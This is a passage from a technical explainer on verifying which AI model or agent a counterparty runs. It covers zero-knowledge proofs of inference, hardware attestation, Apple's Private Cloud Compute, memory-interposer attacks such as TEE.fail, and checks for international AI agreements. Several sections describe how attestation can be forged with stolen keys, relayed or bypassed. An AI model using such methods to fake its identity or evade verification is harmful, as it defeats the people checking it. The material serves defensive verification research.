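Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider of the ordinary model will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and that each failure reveals something about the hidden calculation. He proposes recording the real floating-point computation instead and proving that its steps are correct within a rounding tolerance. Proving every step would take too much computation, so the system proves a random sample.

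### Proving only a sample

Sampling catches a provider that falsifies a large part of the computation. In Song's default setting, a provider that falsifies half of it has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing all 105 random checks. Even with 2⁶⁴ private attempts, its chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹.

The same setting accepts a reply in which just under half of the tokens break the model's sampling rule. Song accepts this because he is mainly concerned with providers that substitute cheaper models to save money, and he explicitly says the system is not meant to catch small changes to the output. For Leeds this is a serious gap, since York could change "order" to "cancel" by altering one token. The design is also at an early stage. Song works alone, and the largest model for which he reports a full proof time has 0.6 billion parameters.

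*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in sampled layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result at that size comes from one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces heavy proofs with random checks. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to all the numbers it computed, and the verifier follows a random path back from an output to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. Making the commitment takes the provider 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a path takes 12.4. Allen and colleagues explain that this works against a provider that runs the wrong model but reports its numbers honestly, because a different model leaves visibly different numbers. Whether it can stop a provider that invents the numbers is still open.

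### What York can still do with a valid proof

Suppose York sends Leeds a full proof, with every token checked, that its model wrote "order 500 pumps". Leeds first has to know which model that is. If the weights are public, anyone can compute Sable's published value from them. If the weights are secret, Leeds learns only that York used the weights it fixed earlier, which could be those of any model York chose. The proof is still useful if Leeds or an auditor tested the model beforehand and required a proof for each test answer, because York would then need the same weights on Friday to produce another valid proof.

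Leeds also relies on its own checking software. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The verifiers agreed on every test proof. However, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, according to Help Net Security.

Even if the model is the right one and the software is sound, the proof covers only one calculation. Song describes his proofs as showing that the prover has a record of the computation, not which processor did what. York could compute the answer in one building and prove it in another a week later. Like replay, the proof therefore doesn't establish the exclusivity claim.

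York could also prove one output and act on another. Its model writes "order 500 pumps", York sends Leeds the proof, and a different program sends the manufacturer a cancellation. The manufacturer could prevent this by accepting orders and cancellations from York only with a valid proof that they came from the agreed model. Allen and colleagues describe this arrangement for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can release a payment only after checking a proof. Under the manufacturer's rule, York could not substitute another model's decision, but it could still feed the agreed model a false stock level, as with replay, or send nothing.

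Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes proving something about the action instead of the model. He translates a rule into an expression that is zero exactly when the rule holds. Let q be the number of pumps ordered and d the day of the week, with Friday as 5. The rule "order 500 pumps on Friday" becomes

(q − 500)² + (d − 5)² = 0,

because a sum of squares is zero only if each square is. York would attach a proof that its order satisfies the equation, and Leeds would not have to care which model made the decision. Gabbay notes that such a proof does not show that the rule is the right one. A rule that left out later cancellations would let York order on Friday morning and cancel in the afternoon.

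### Proving a file and proving a run

York could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its secret code has a certain property, such as containing the rule about 500 pumps. This proof would be about a file, and Allen and colleagues warn that it "provides no binding to a live running instance". The proof would keep the code private, but it would support the identity claim no better than showing Leeds the code openly.

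A proof that a program with a given published value turned input x into output y supports the identity claim only for that run. It may also leave out part of what an agent can do. Zhou gives the example of BAID, which ties an agent's identity to a cryptographic commitment to its program and proves that the program ran. An agent can gain new tools while it is running without any change to the program file. If York's agent could not cancel orders on Monday but gained a tool for it on Wednesday, BAID's published value would stay the same.

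Another gap is that a proof about a hidden value need not show which program produced that value. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by combining the proof with remote attestation. The hardware's signed report includes a hash of the hidden value, and the proof incorporates a hash of the report, so York cannot pair either one with a substitute for the other. If Leeds trusts the hardware, it then has evidence of which program read the value.

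## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attestation by hardware

A processor can hold a secret key that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can use it to sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. Sending that statement to another party is called *remote attestation*. York's server could send one to Leeds, and York could not forge it without the key. Leeds could check the statement without the model's weights or a replay of its output, but would have to trust the company that made the processor.

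### How the hardware reports what it loaded

York would run its agent in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report what it loaded. Details differ between manufacturers, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
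2. When the environment starts, trusted code hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the agent. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register.
3. The agent creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE and keeps the private one there.
4. Leeds sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the register's value and a hash of the challenge and the agent's public key.
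6. Leeds checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's own key, and compares the register's value with the one it expects.
7. If everything matches, Leeds encrypts its messages with the agent's public key.

The register in step 2 follows a simple rule. If R is its current value, c is the next piece of software, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then

new R = H(R ‖ H(c)).

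The register's final value depends on every piece of software that loaded and on the order in which they loaded. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, because doing so would require finding an input that produces a given hash. A malicious component can record false hashes for whatever loads after it, but the component before it has already recorded the malicious component's own hash.

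The challenge stops York from sending an old report saved before it changed the software. The encryption key stops York from passing Leeds's challenge to an honest machine and returning that machine's genuine report while a different machine handles the conversation. Because the report covers the honest agent's public key, the other machine could not read anything Leeds sent. This works only if the honest agent keeps its private key secret, which Leeds has to check in the agent's code. Leeds should also check that the report shows current firmware and that debugging mode is off, since that mode can let the owner look inside the TEE.

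RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 description of remote attestation, names the parties. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence, here York's server. The *verifier* judges the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the verdict. Leeds could do both jobs or leave the judging to a specialist. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space, a service for organisations that want to pool data without showing it to one another, can now have Intel check the reports instead of Google. They no longer have to trust Google about what runs on Google's machines, though Intel makes processors whose reports it checks. RFC 9334 also names an *endorser*, usually the chip maker, which vouches for the signing key, and a *reference value provider*, which states what hash the right software should have.

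A valid report is direct evidence for the identity claim, because it comes from the machine that is running the program. It is weaker evidence for the other claims. The register records what was loaded, so exploiting a bug in the running agent doesn't change the report. Leeds would need a new report on Friday, with a new challenge, and even that would not cover York's other machines.

### How an iPhone decides which server to trust

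Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, and Apple wanted to assure users that nobody else, including its own staff, could read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its engineers' account of the design, notes that phones had no widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud service was running the software its operator claimed.

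The original PCC servers use Apple's own chips, which include the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor also found in iPhones. A server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Once the Secure Enclave has loaded the list, nobody can change it while the server is running. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, which administrators normally use to get into a machine. As a result, the attestation covers all the code on the server and stays informative for longer than it would on a machine where an administrator could install new software after start-up.

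Apple's documentation for organisations that manage its devices gives an idea of what a Secure Enclave report contains. The report includes identifiers for the main board, the public key being attested, and hashes of software such as the Secure Enclave's operating system. The device computes these hashes as it starts and stores them in hardware registers.

Phones use a public log to decide which hashes to accept. Apple adds the hashes of every PCC release to the log, and nobody can later remove an entry without detection. A signature alone would not be enough, because Apple could sign a special release that copies users' requests and install it on a few servers. With the log, a phone accepts only releases that Apple has listed publicly.

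When a phone needs help from PCC, it goes through the following steps:

1. It asks for available servers through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
2. Apple's load balancer, which assigns requests to servers, returns a small set of servers without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
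4. It encrypts the key to the request so that only the servers that passed can unlock it.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

A server running unlogged software therefore receives nothing it can read. The relay and anonymous routing limit what an attacker who has physically broken into one server can do. The attacker would see a small share of all requests but could not direct a chosen person's requests to that server.

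This design avoids the exclusivity problem because its purpose is privacy. Apple may run thousands of other programs on other machines, but none of them can read a request without the key. The Leeds example lacks this protection because a second program in York can cancel the order without anything from Leeds.

### What researchers can check and what rests on Apple

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release, so that researchers can compute its measurements and compare them with the log. It publishes source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out much of the rest from machine instructions. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine, modify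 it and run demonstration models on it.

Apple may publish the images after phones have started to use them. Its deadline is 90 days after a release enters the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Until then, a phone can confirm that a server runs a listed release, but outsiders may not have examined that release. The log makes it likely that someone would eventually catch Apple if it published a malicious release, but it does not prevent harm before then.

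Apple designs the chips, writes the server software, issues the servers' certificates and writes the phone software that checks them. If it issued a certificate for a key stored outside any Secure Enclave, a phone could not detect it. Apple tries to make this hard to do in secret. Its staff photograph the components in high resolution before sealing each server, several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process. The reliability of every certificate a phone accepts therefore depends on procedures carried out by people.

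A flaw that Apple fixed in 2026 shows how a correct hash can miss tampering. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the researcher Drinor Selmanaj found that faulty start-up checks let him add files to a server and redirect its activity logs to his own machine. The logs did not contain the text of requests, but they showed which app had sent each request and how long it was. When he compared attestations, the tampered server's matched a clean one's because the measurement covered the installed software but not the files he had added. Selmanaj worked in Apple's research environment, not on servers that handle customers' requests, and Apple paid him $150,000. For Leeds, this means a matching hash can identify the agent correctly while some other file changes what the agent does.

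### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to data centres it does not own. Some of its new features use models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini, and those models run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware: Intel processors with TDX (Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines), NVIDIA graphics processors with similar protections, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices still trust only releases that it has approved.

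The change removes one weakness of the original design, which was that a single company both made the hardware and ran the service. For components that could leak user data, Apple now requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key, for example, should not be enough to fake a server. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. It treats the host's software as something it must publish and secure, instead of relying only on the isolation between virtual machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of this host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

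The system was incomplete at launch, and Apple described it as "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported that the regions and capacity were undisclosed and that an updated security guide would follow later that year. Christoffel's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) reported that Apple added a notice in July for features that send data to Google's servers.

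Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the attestation works, Google cannot comply just by installing different software, because phones would not use the altered servers. But Google's staff have physical access to the machines, and a physical attack might expose a TEE's signing key.

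PCC is also taking on work that is harder to verify than answering a single question. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, compared two versions of the contents page of Apple's PCC security guide. The newer version adds chapters on agents that use tools across several servers and conversations that keep a limited amount of information from one request to the next. It also describes settings that administrators can change while a server is running. The same code can behave differently under different settings, so it matters whether a release hash covers the settings as well as the code.

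### Similar services from Google and WhatsApp

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on Google's phones. Like Apple with the original PCC, Google designs the AI chips, writes the software and operates the servers, and the phone checks an attestation before sending data.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, can summarise unread messages without letting Meta read them. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors, so the companies that vouch for the hardware do not run the service. The app also checks a server's measurements against a ledger that a third party keeps. This arrangement is closer to what Leeds would need, since York does not make chips and Leeds would not trust York's own record of its software.

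All three services attest to their software mainly to protect users' data. A user learns that a server runs an approved release, and that the release should delete the request afterwards. Attestation does not establish whether the model is as good as the company claims.

### Confidential processors and graphics cards

York could get similar hardware from a cloud company. The two main technologies for ordinary server processors are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Each runs a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, in memory that the host cannot read. AMD derives the key that signs the attestation report partly from the chip's firmware version. If York went back to an older version with a known flaw, the key would change and Leeds could reject the report. With either technology, the program can put 64 bytes of its own data into the report, enough for the hash that ties the challenge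 to the program's encryption key.

A large language model also needs a graphics processor. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Cai and colleagues explain that this has to work together with TDX or SEV-SNP because the main program still runs on the ordinary processor, which sends work to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection. The graphics processor produces its own signed report, but this covers only the device and its firmware, so evidence about which model it is running has to come from the virtual machine.

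Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3 8B on one H100, with and without the TEE:

| Measurement | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

Providers usually handle many requests at once and charge by the token, so Cai and colleagues consider the 2.9 per cent figure the most relevant. Zero-knowledge systems such as Sable and FlashProve multiply the work by 40 or more. But the 2.9 per cent figure comes from a test of a small model that fits on one graphics processor. A frontier model is spread over many processors that constantly exchange data, and the test did not measure the overhead of protecting that traffic.

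The hardware became easier to rent in June 2026, when Google offered a preview of virtual machines that combine AMD's technology with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper card than the H100. Lugani and Narjala also announced free software that opens an encrypted connection to a model only after checking the server's attestation. They announced, too, that Google can now move a running program on some of its confidential virtual machines to different hardware during maintenance without interrupting it. A report that York obtained on Monday might then describe a processor that no longer runs the agent, which is another reason for Leeds to ask again on Friday.

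A shared TEE could also replace the shared computing device that Tennenholtz's program games depend on. If both hospitals loaded their agents into one attested environment, that environment could give each agent the other's real code. As with proofs, the manufacturer would have to refuse orders and cancellations from outside the environment.

### Finding the right hash

An attestation report contains a hash, which Leeds cannot use without knowing what file it belongs to. Leeds needs a *reference value*, a published hash that somebody has linked to software that people have examined. If York's agent is open source, Leeds or an independent party can rebuild it and compute the value. A value that York only states could belong to any program, just as a proof about secret weights could concern any model.

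The value also has to cover everything that matters. Cai and colleagues describe how to extend it step by step from a virtual machine's first instructions to a model's weights:

1. The hardware's measurement covers the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small set of start-up files, and the text of the start-up command.
2. A program among the start-up files checks the contents of the disk. In the researchers' own example, the start-up command contains the expected checksum.
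3. The inference program, which is on that disk, hashes the weights when it loads them and refuses any file with the wrong hash.

A single number in the signed report then covers the whole chain. If York replaced the weights, the inference program would reject them. If York removed that check from the inference program, the disk would have the wrong checksum, and if York changed the expected checksum, the hardware's measurement would change. York could also put the temperature, system prompt and other settings on the disk, which would prevent faults like a reseller running the right weights with their reasoning cut short. As with replay and proofs, the chain doesn't cover anything the agent reads later.

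For an open-weight model, anyone can hash the published file and compare. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for a hash of its weights. Customers could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the name always referred to the same ones.

The inference program is a bigger obstacle. Cai and colleagues say it must be open source for customers to verify it, because a closed program could report the right hash and then use other weights. Apple notes that providers often treat their serving software as proprietary. As a compromise, Apple publishes its binaries and only some of its source code, which keeps more of the design private but makes review slower and less certain.

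### What the model companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identify their closed models by name, often with a version number or date. They also publish system cards, which report how a model performed in tests, including safety tests. None of them appears to publish a hash of the weights or the serving software behind a model's name, or to give customers of its ordinary API an attested report that identifies the model. Anthropic's FlashProve addresses the same problem, but the company demonstrated it on another developer's model.

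A customer therefore cannot check that the model answering today is the one that answered last month, or the one described in the system card. The company could publish a hash of the weights it says it tested for safety, and a TEE could then attest that the same weights were answering customers. An outside evaluator would still have to confirm that the tests took place and that the company reported them fully.

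The gap has practical causes besides secrecy. A provider may serve one model at several levels of precision, update the surrounding software every few days, and route requests between data centres with different chips. Each variant would need its own reference value, and each update would need a new one. Apple has shown with its log that a large company can publish values for every release of a service it controls from the phone to the server. But customers who buy API access write their own software, so they would have to check the reports themselves or pay someone to do it.

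So far, demand for attestation has come mostly from customers worried about their data. A user quoted by InfoQ sorts cloud AI services into three kinds: those that can read and keep prompts, those that promise to keep nothing, and those whose operators cannot read prompts. A service of the last kind could still run a cheaper model than the one it advertises if its TEE's attestation does not cover the weights.

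York can avoid this by running an open-weight model in its own TEE. If York's agent calls a closed model instead, Leeds can get a signed report of the agent's code but not of the model that decides whether to order or cancel.

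## TEE.fail and other physical attacks on attestation hardware

Attestation works only as long as the chip's signing key stays secret. With the key from its own server, York could sign a report naming the agreed agent while running any program it liked. York owns the server, so it can open the case and attach equipment. In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that the equipment needed costs less than $1,000.

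### Three attacks through the memory slots

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and a TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. All three attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so the encrypted data passes through it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the one for Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, and then TEE.fail for newer memory. In the table, SGX is Intel's older TEE technology, which isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

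| Attack | Affected hardware | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | about $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | under $1,000 | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys (Intel); secret keys from inside a virtual machine (AMD) |

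The Battering RAM team says its device passes all trust checks at server startup and can be switched to attack mode later (The Hacker News, 2025). SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's device can be made from second-hand electronics. Intel acknowledges that both DDR4 attacks can reach SGX attestation keys.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that tapping memory traffic could reveal which memory addresses a protected program was using. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and that companies using TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises. The TEE.fail set-up cost less than a hundredth of that amount, and the researchers think hobbyists could build it.

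### What an attacker can do with the keys

With the Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a verifier who required current firmware would still have accepted the forgeries. York could put any hash in such a report, including one that covers the model's weights.

The researchers also bypassed attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Only the virtual machine's report ties a graphics processor to a particular server, so by forging that report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model chat service without any TEE protection, and it passed both attestation checks.

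On AMD hardware, TEE.fail reports recovering signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. It does not report extracting AMD's attestation key, but York could still use this kind of attack to impersonate the agent. The real agent would start in a real TEE and get a genuine report covering its public key. York would then extract the matching private key and use it on another machine to read Leeds's messages and answer in the agent's name.

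*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind AMD's attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older generation of its server processors. AMD derives the key from this secret and the firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can presumably compute the key for the latest firmware too, and installing an update would not help.

The services that Chuang and colleagues attacked include BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars in value each month. A dishonest operator could have seen other people's transactions and traded ahead of them without being noticed. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private. All of Secret's validators, the machines that run the network, share one master key, so the researchers got the key for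 the whole network by breaking into the TEE of a single validator.

York would not need a large incentive either. If another supplier undercut the manufacturer by $3 a pump, York would save $1,500 on 500 pumps, more than the equipment costs. Skilled labour would add to the cost, but York could reuse the stolen key in every later deal. In the earlier calculation, a check had to catch at least a third of cheats to sustain cooperation. This check would catch none of the cheats who sign reports with a stolen genuine key, as long as nobody knows the key is stolen.

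### Why server memory is exposed

WireTap and TEE.fail work because Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption for server memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can match encrypted values to the data they represent without learning the key.

The SGX in Intel's older desktop processors did not have this weakness. It mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. It also had *integrity* protection, which detects altered data, and *freshness* protection, which detects old data that someone has put back. These checks take time and space, and according to Chuang and colleagues the older design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Dropping the checks let Intel raise the limit to a terabyte. A 70-billion-parameter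 language model with two bytes per weight needs about 140 gigabytes, more than 270 times the old limit and far too large for the older design.

Newer Intel servers can restore part of the protection with a mode that, according to Intel, adds a 29-bit integrity value to encrypted memory. An attacker who had to guess the value would get a change through about once in 537 million attempts. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. The mode does not stop an attacker who only reads the memory traffic, because reading changes nothing in memory.

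Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and instead proposes checking who has custody of the machine.

### The manufacturers' position

AMD and Intel both say that their products do not promise to resist these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures. Intel does not plan to list the two DDR4 attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack has not changed its position. Intel had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Months before the attacks became public, *Narrowing the Gap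 between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out that users of these products have to trust the place where the machine is kept.

The position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider guards its buildings, has a reputation to lose and has signed an enforceable contract. The customer mostly worries about hackers, other tenants and administrators with remote access, and TEEs still help against all three.

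Even so, the exclusion weakens a common selling point of TEEs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. KU Leuven says the technology is designed to protect data even from the cloud provider. After these attacks, that protection still holds against the provider's software and remote staff, but not against a technician who can fit an interposer.

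The exclusion is much harder to accept when the machine belongs to the party under suspicion. York has a reason to cheat and unrestricted physical access to its own servers. Many blockchain networks face a similar problem because they let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it is. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that runs such services, says the problem also arises outside blockchains, for example when health institutes pool patient data to train an AI model on someone else's machines.

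### A genuine machine, but which one?

Even if nobody has stolen Intel's or AMD's keys and York sends a genuine report, Leeds can't tell from it where the machine is. The report would look the same whether the machine was in a guarded data centre or in a basement with an interposer attached.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described a related problem with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), cheap security chips that report what software a computer has loaded. A TPM's certificate shows that its public key belongs to a genuine TPM, but does not identify the computer that contains it. In what Parno called a *cuckoo attack*, malicious software on a computer forwards a user's request for a report to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has a genuine TPM. That TPM correctly reports that the second computer is clean, and the user concludes that the infected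 one is safe.

Parno considered cutting the user's computer off from the network so that the malicious software could not reach the other machine. This fails because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its key in advance and install it in the malicious software. He also considered timing the reply, which should take longer from a distant machine. But a TPM took at least half a second to sign a report, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

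Parno then formalized the situation in logic and derived a contradiction, that the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced it to the premise that if a computer claims to contain a particular chip, it does. One remedy is to substitute a weaker premise, that if a *trusted person* says the chip is in the computer, it is. Parno was not satisfied with leaving this to a third party, who would first have to find out which chip is in the computer. He thought the most secure option was a special socket connected directly to the TPM, which the user must be at the machine to use.

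Attested connections between servers have a partial defence against relay attacks, because the relay machine lacks the private key needed to read the messages. Sakurai argues that if the connection also binds the attestation report to the server's certificate, and the software has no bugs that leak keys, a relay attack requires a physical attack to get the private key. This protects Leeds from outsiders, but York can carry out a physical attack on its own machine.

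### Neutral hosts

The hospitals could both rent machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the pump order. Leeds would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Attestation would still be useful, because Leeds would not have to take the company's word for which program is running. It would rely on the company only to keep people away from the hardware and to say truthfully which machines it owns. An administrator who wanted to help York could not just quietly install another program. Someone would have to tamper with a server in a guarded building or find a software attack like the one on EPYC Milan.

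Leeds still needs evidence that York's agent is on one of the host's machines. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, provides it in four steps:

1. The host reads the unique identifier of each processor from data that the chip maker has signed.
2. It publishes a signed certificate for each processor it owns.
3. Leeds checks York's attestation report in the usual way and takes the processor's identifier from it.
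4. Leeds accepts the report only if the host has published a certificate for that identifier and has not revoked it.

A key stolen from a server in York's basement would not pass step 4, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the basement processor. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai tested Arm's technology only in an emulator because no hardware was available. TEE Anchor assumes no attacker can gain access to the host's machines. If York signed the certificates itself, they would confirm only that York has the machine.

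The manufacturers have similar schemes. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud companies, but apparently not to other organisations. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an owner can sign a statement that it owns a particular machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, sets out a format for these statements. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke them. If the host sold a server to York after one year, the endorsement could remain valid for another four. The host is supposed to reset the machine's identifier before selling it, which would make the old endorsement useless, but Leeds has to rely on the host to do so.

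Flashbots helped develop a more thorough scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, which also checks the host's software. The host's TPM signs a report of the software the host started, and York's attestation report includes a hash of the TPM's key. Leeds checks both reports, along with the cloud company's certificate for the TPM. If York combined a report from its basement with one from a cloud machine, the keys would not match.

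This means Leeds must also trust the TPM and its maker. Sakurai cites a 2020 attack that broke TPM attestation without physical access. Interposers can also attack the connection between a TPM and the processor. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, describes a way to mitigate such attacks in its draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026). The scheme is also slower than TEE Anchor, since a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and it requires access to the TPM, which many cloud companies don't give their customers.

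### Registries and seals

Some users don't want to depend on one company's word about where its machines are. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a joint registry that ties processors to known locations. According to Sakurai, adding a machine takes measures such as in-person inspection by members and tamper-evident radio beacons, as well as a majority vote. Leeds would have to trust the witnesses and most of the voting members, and the operator would face a slow, expensive process. A single dishonest host could do less damage than under the other schemes, since other members would have to accept its claim about a machine.

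Leeds could also let York keep the server but insist on a tamper-evident enclosure. A seal reveals an attack only when someone inspects it, possibly long after Friday. A beacon can signal an attack sooner, but Leeds then has to trust whoever made and installed it. Computers that protect themselves against physical attack are an older idea. Parno mentions the IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor that most computer makers left out because of its cost. They chose TPMs instead, which are cheaper partly because they only have to resist software attacks.

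### Several manufacturers and revoked keys

Requiring attestation from two independent vendors, as Apple does on Google's machines, is a good defence against a stolen key when the thief is an outsider or the second vendor's hardware is harder to attack. It works less well against York, which could attack both components in its own server room. The NVIDIA case also shows that a second report helps only if something reliable ties it to the same machine. Leeds would have more protection if two organisations held the machines, each with hardware from a different manufacturer, and both had to approve the order, because York would then need physical access to both sites.

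Chip makers can also revoke the certificate of a processor whose key has leaked, after which verifiers reject its reports. But someone must first discover and report the theft, and York would not report its own. Sakurai adds that a manufacturer may take time to act on a report, so TEE Anchor lets the host revoke its own certificate immediately. A manufacturer could revoke the certificates of every vulnerable processor without waiting for evidence of theft, but verifiers would then reject reports from honest owners' processors too. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all TEEs on commercially available servers.

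## Checking an agreement between states that no undeclared model is running

Even if York's server passes every check, only the manufacturer can stop York from cancelling the order from a second machine. Two states that agree to limit AI have no such third party. If they promise not to train models above a certain size, a secret training run breaks the agreement even if nothing leaves the building. Each state therefore needs evidence for the exclusivity claim, which is that the other runs nothing else relevant to the agreement.

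Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out how states might get it. They consider only large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for months. Each state confidentially declares its large clusters and what it runs on them, and the other state checks that:

- the declared work took place as described;
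- the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- no undeclared clusters exist.

The search for other work and the search for undeclared clusters together cover the exclusivity claim. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest check.

### Six layers of evidence

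Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle perform all four checks, so that one layer can fail without the whole system failing.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data on each chip, through signed logs | Chips may have flaws or hidden backdoors |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Reconstructing the work from the traffic is an unsolved problem |
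| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Small workloads fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Other states can't easily check the findings |

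Physical attacks like TEE.fail are a serious problem for the first layer, because the state under inspection owns the chips. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

States could add network taps and sensors to existing data centres as separate devices. A tap on every chip would capture the most data, but engineers would have to redesign very fast proprietary connections to fit it. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. At 100 gigabytes a second, each would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting the tap at the edge of the data centre. A gateway would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts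 for that traffic. The design is still schematic, and it does not try to find undeclared computers elsewhere.

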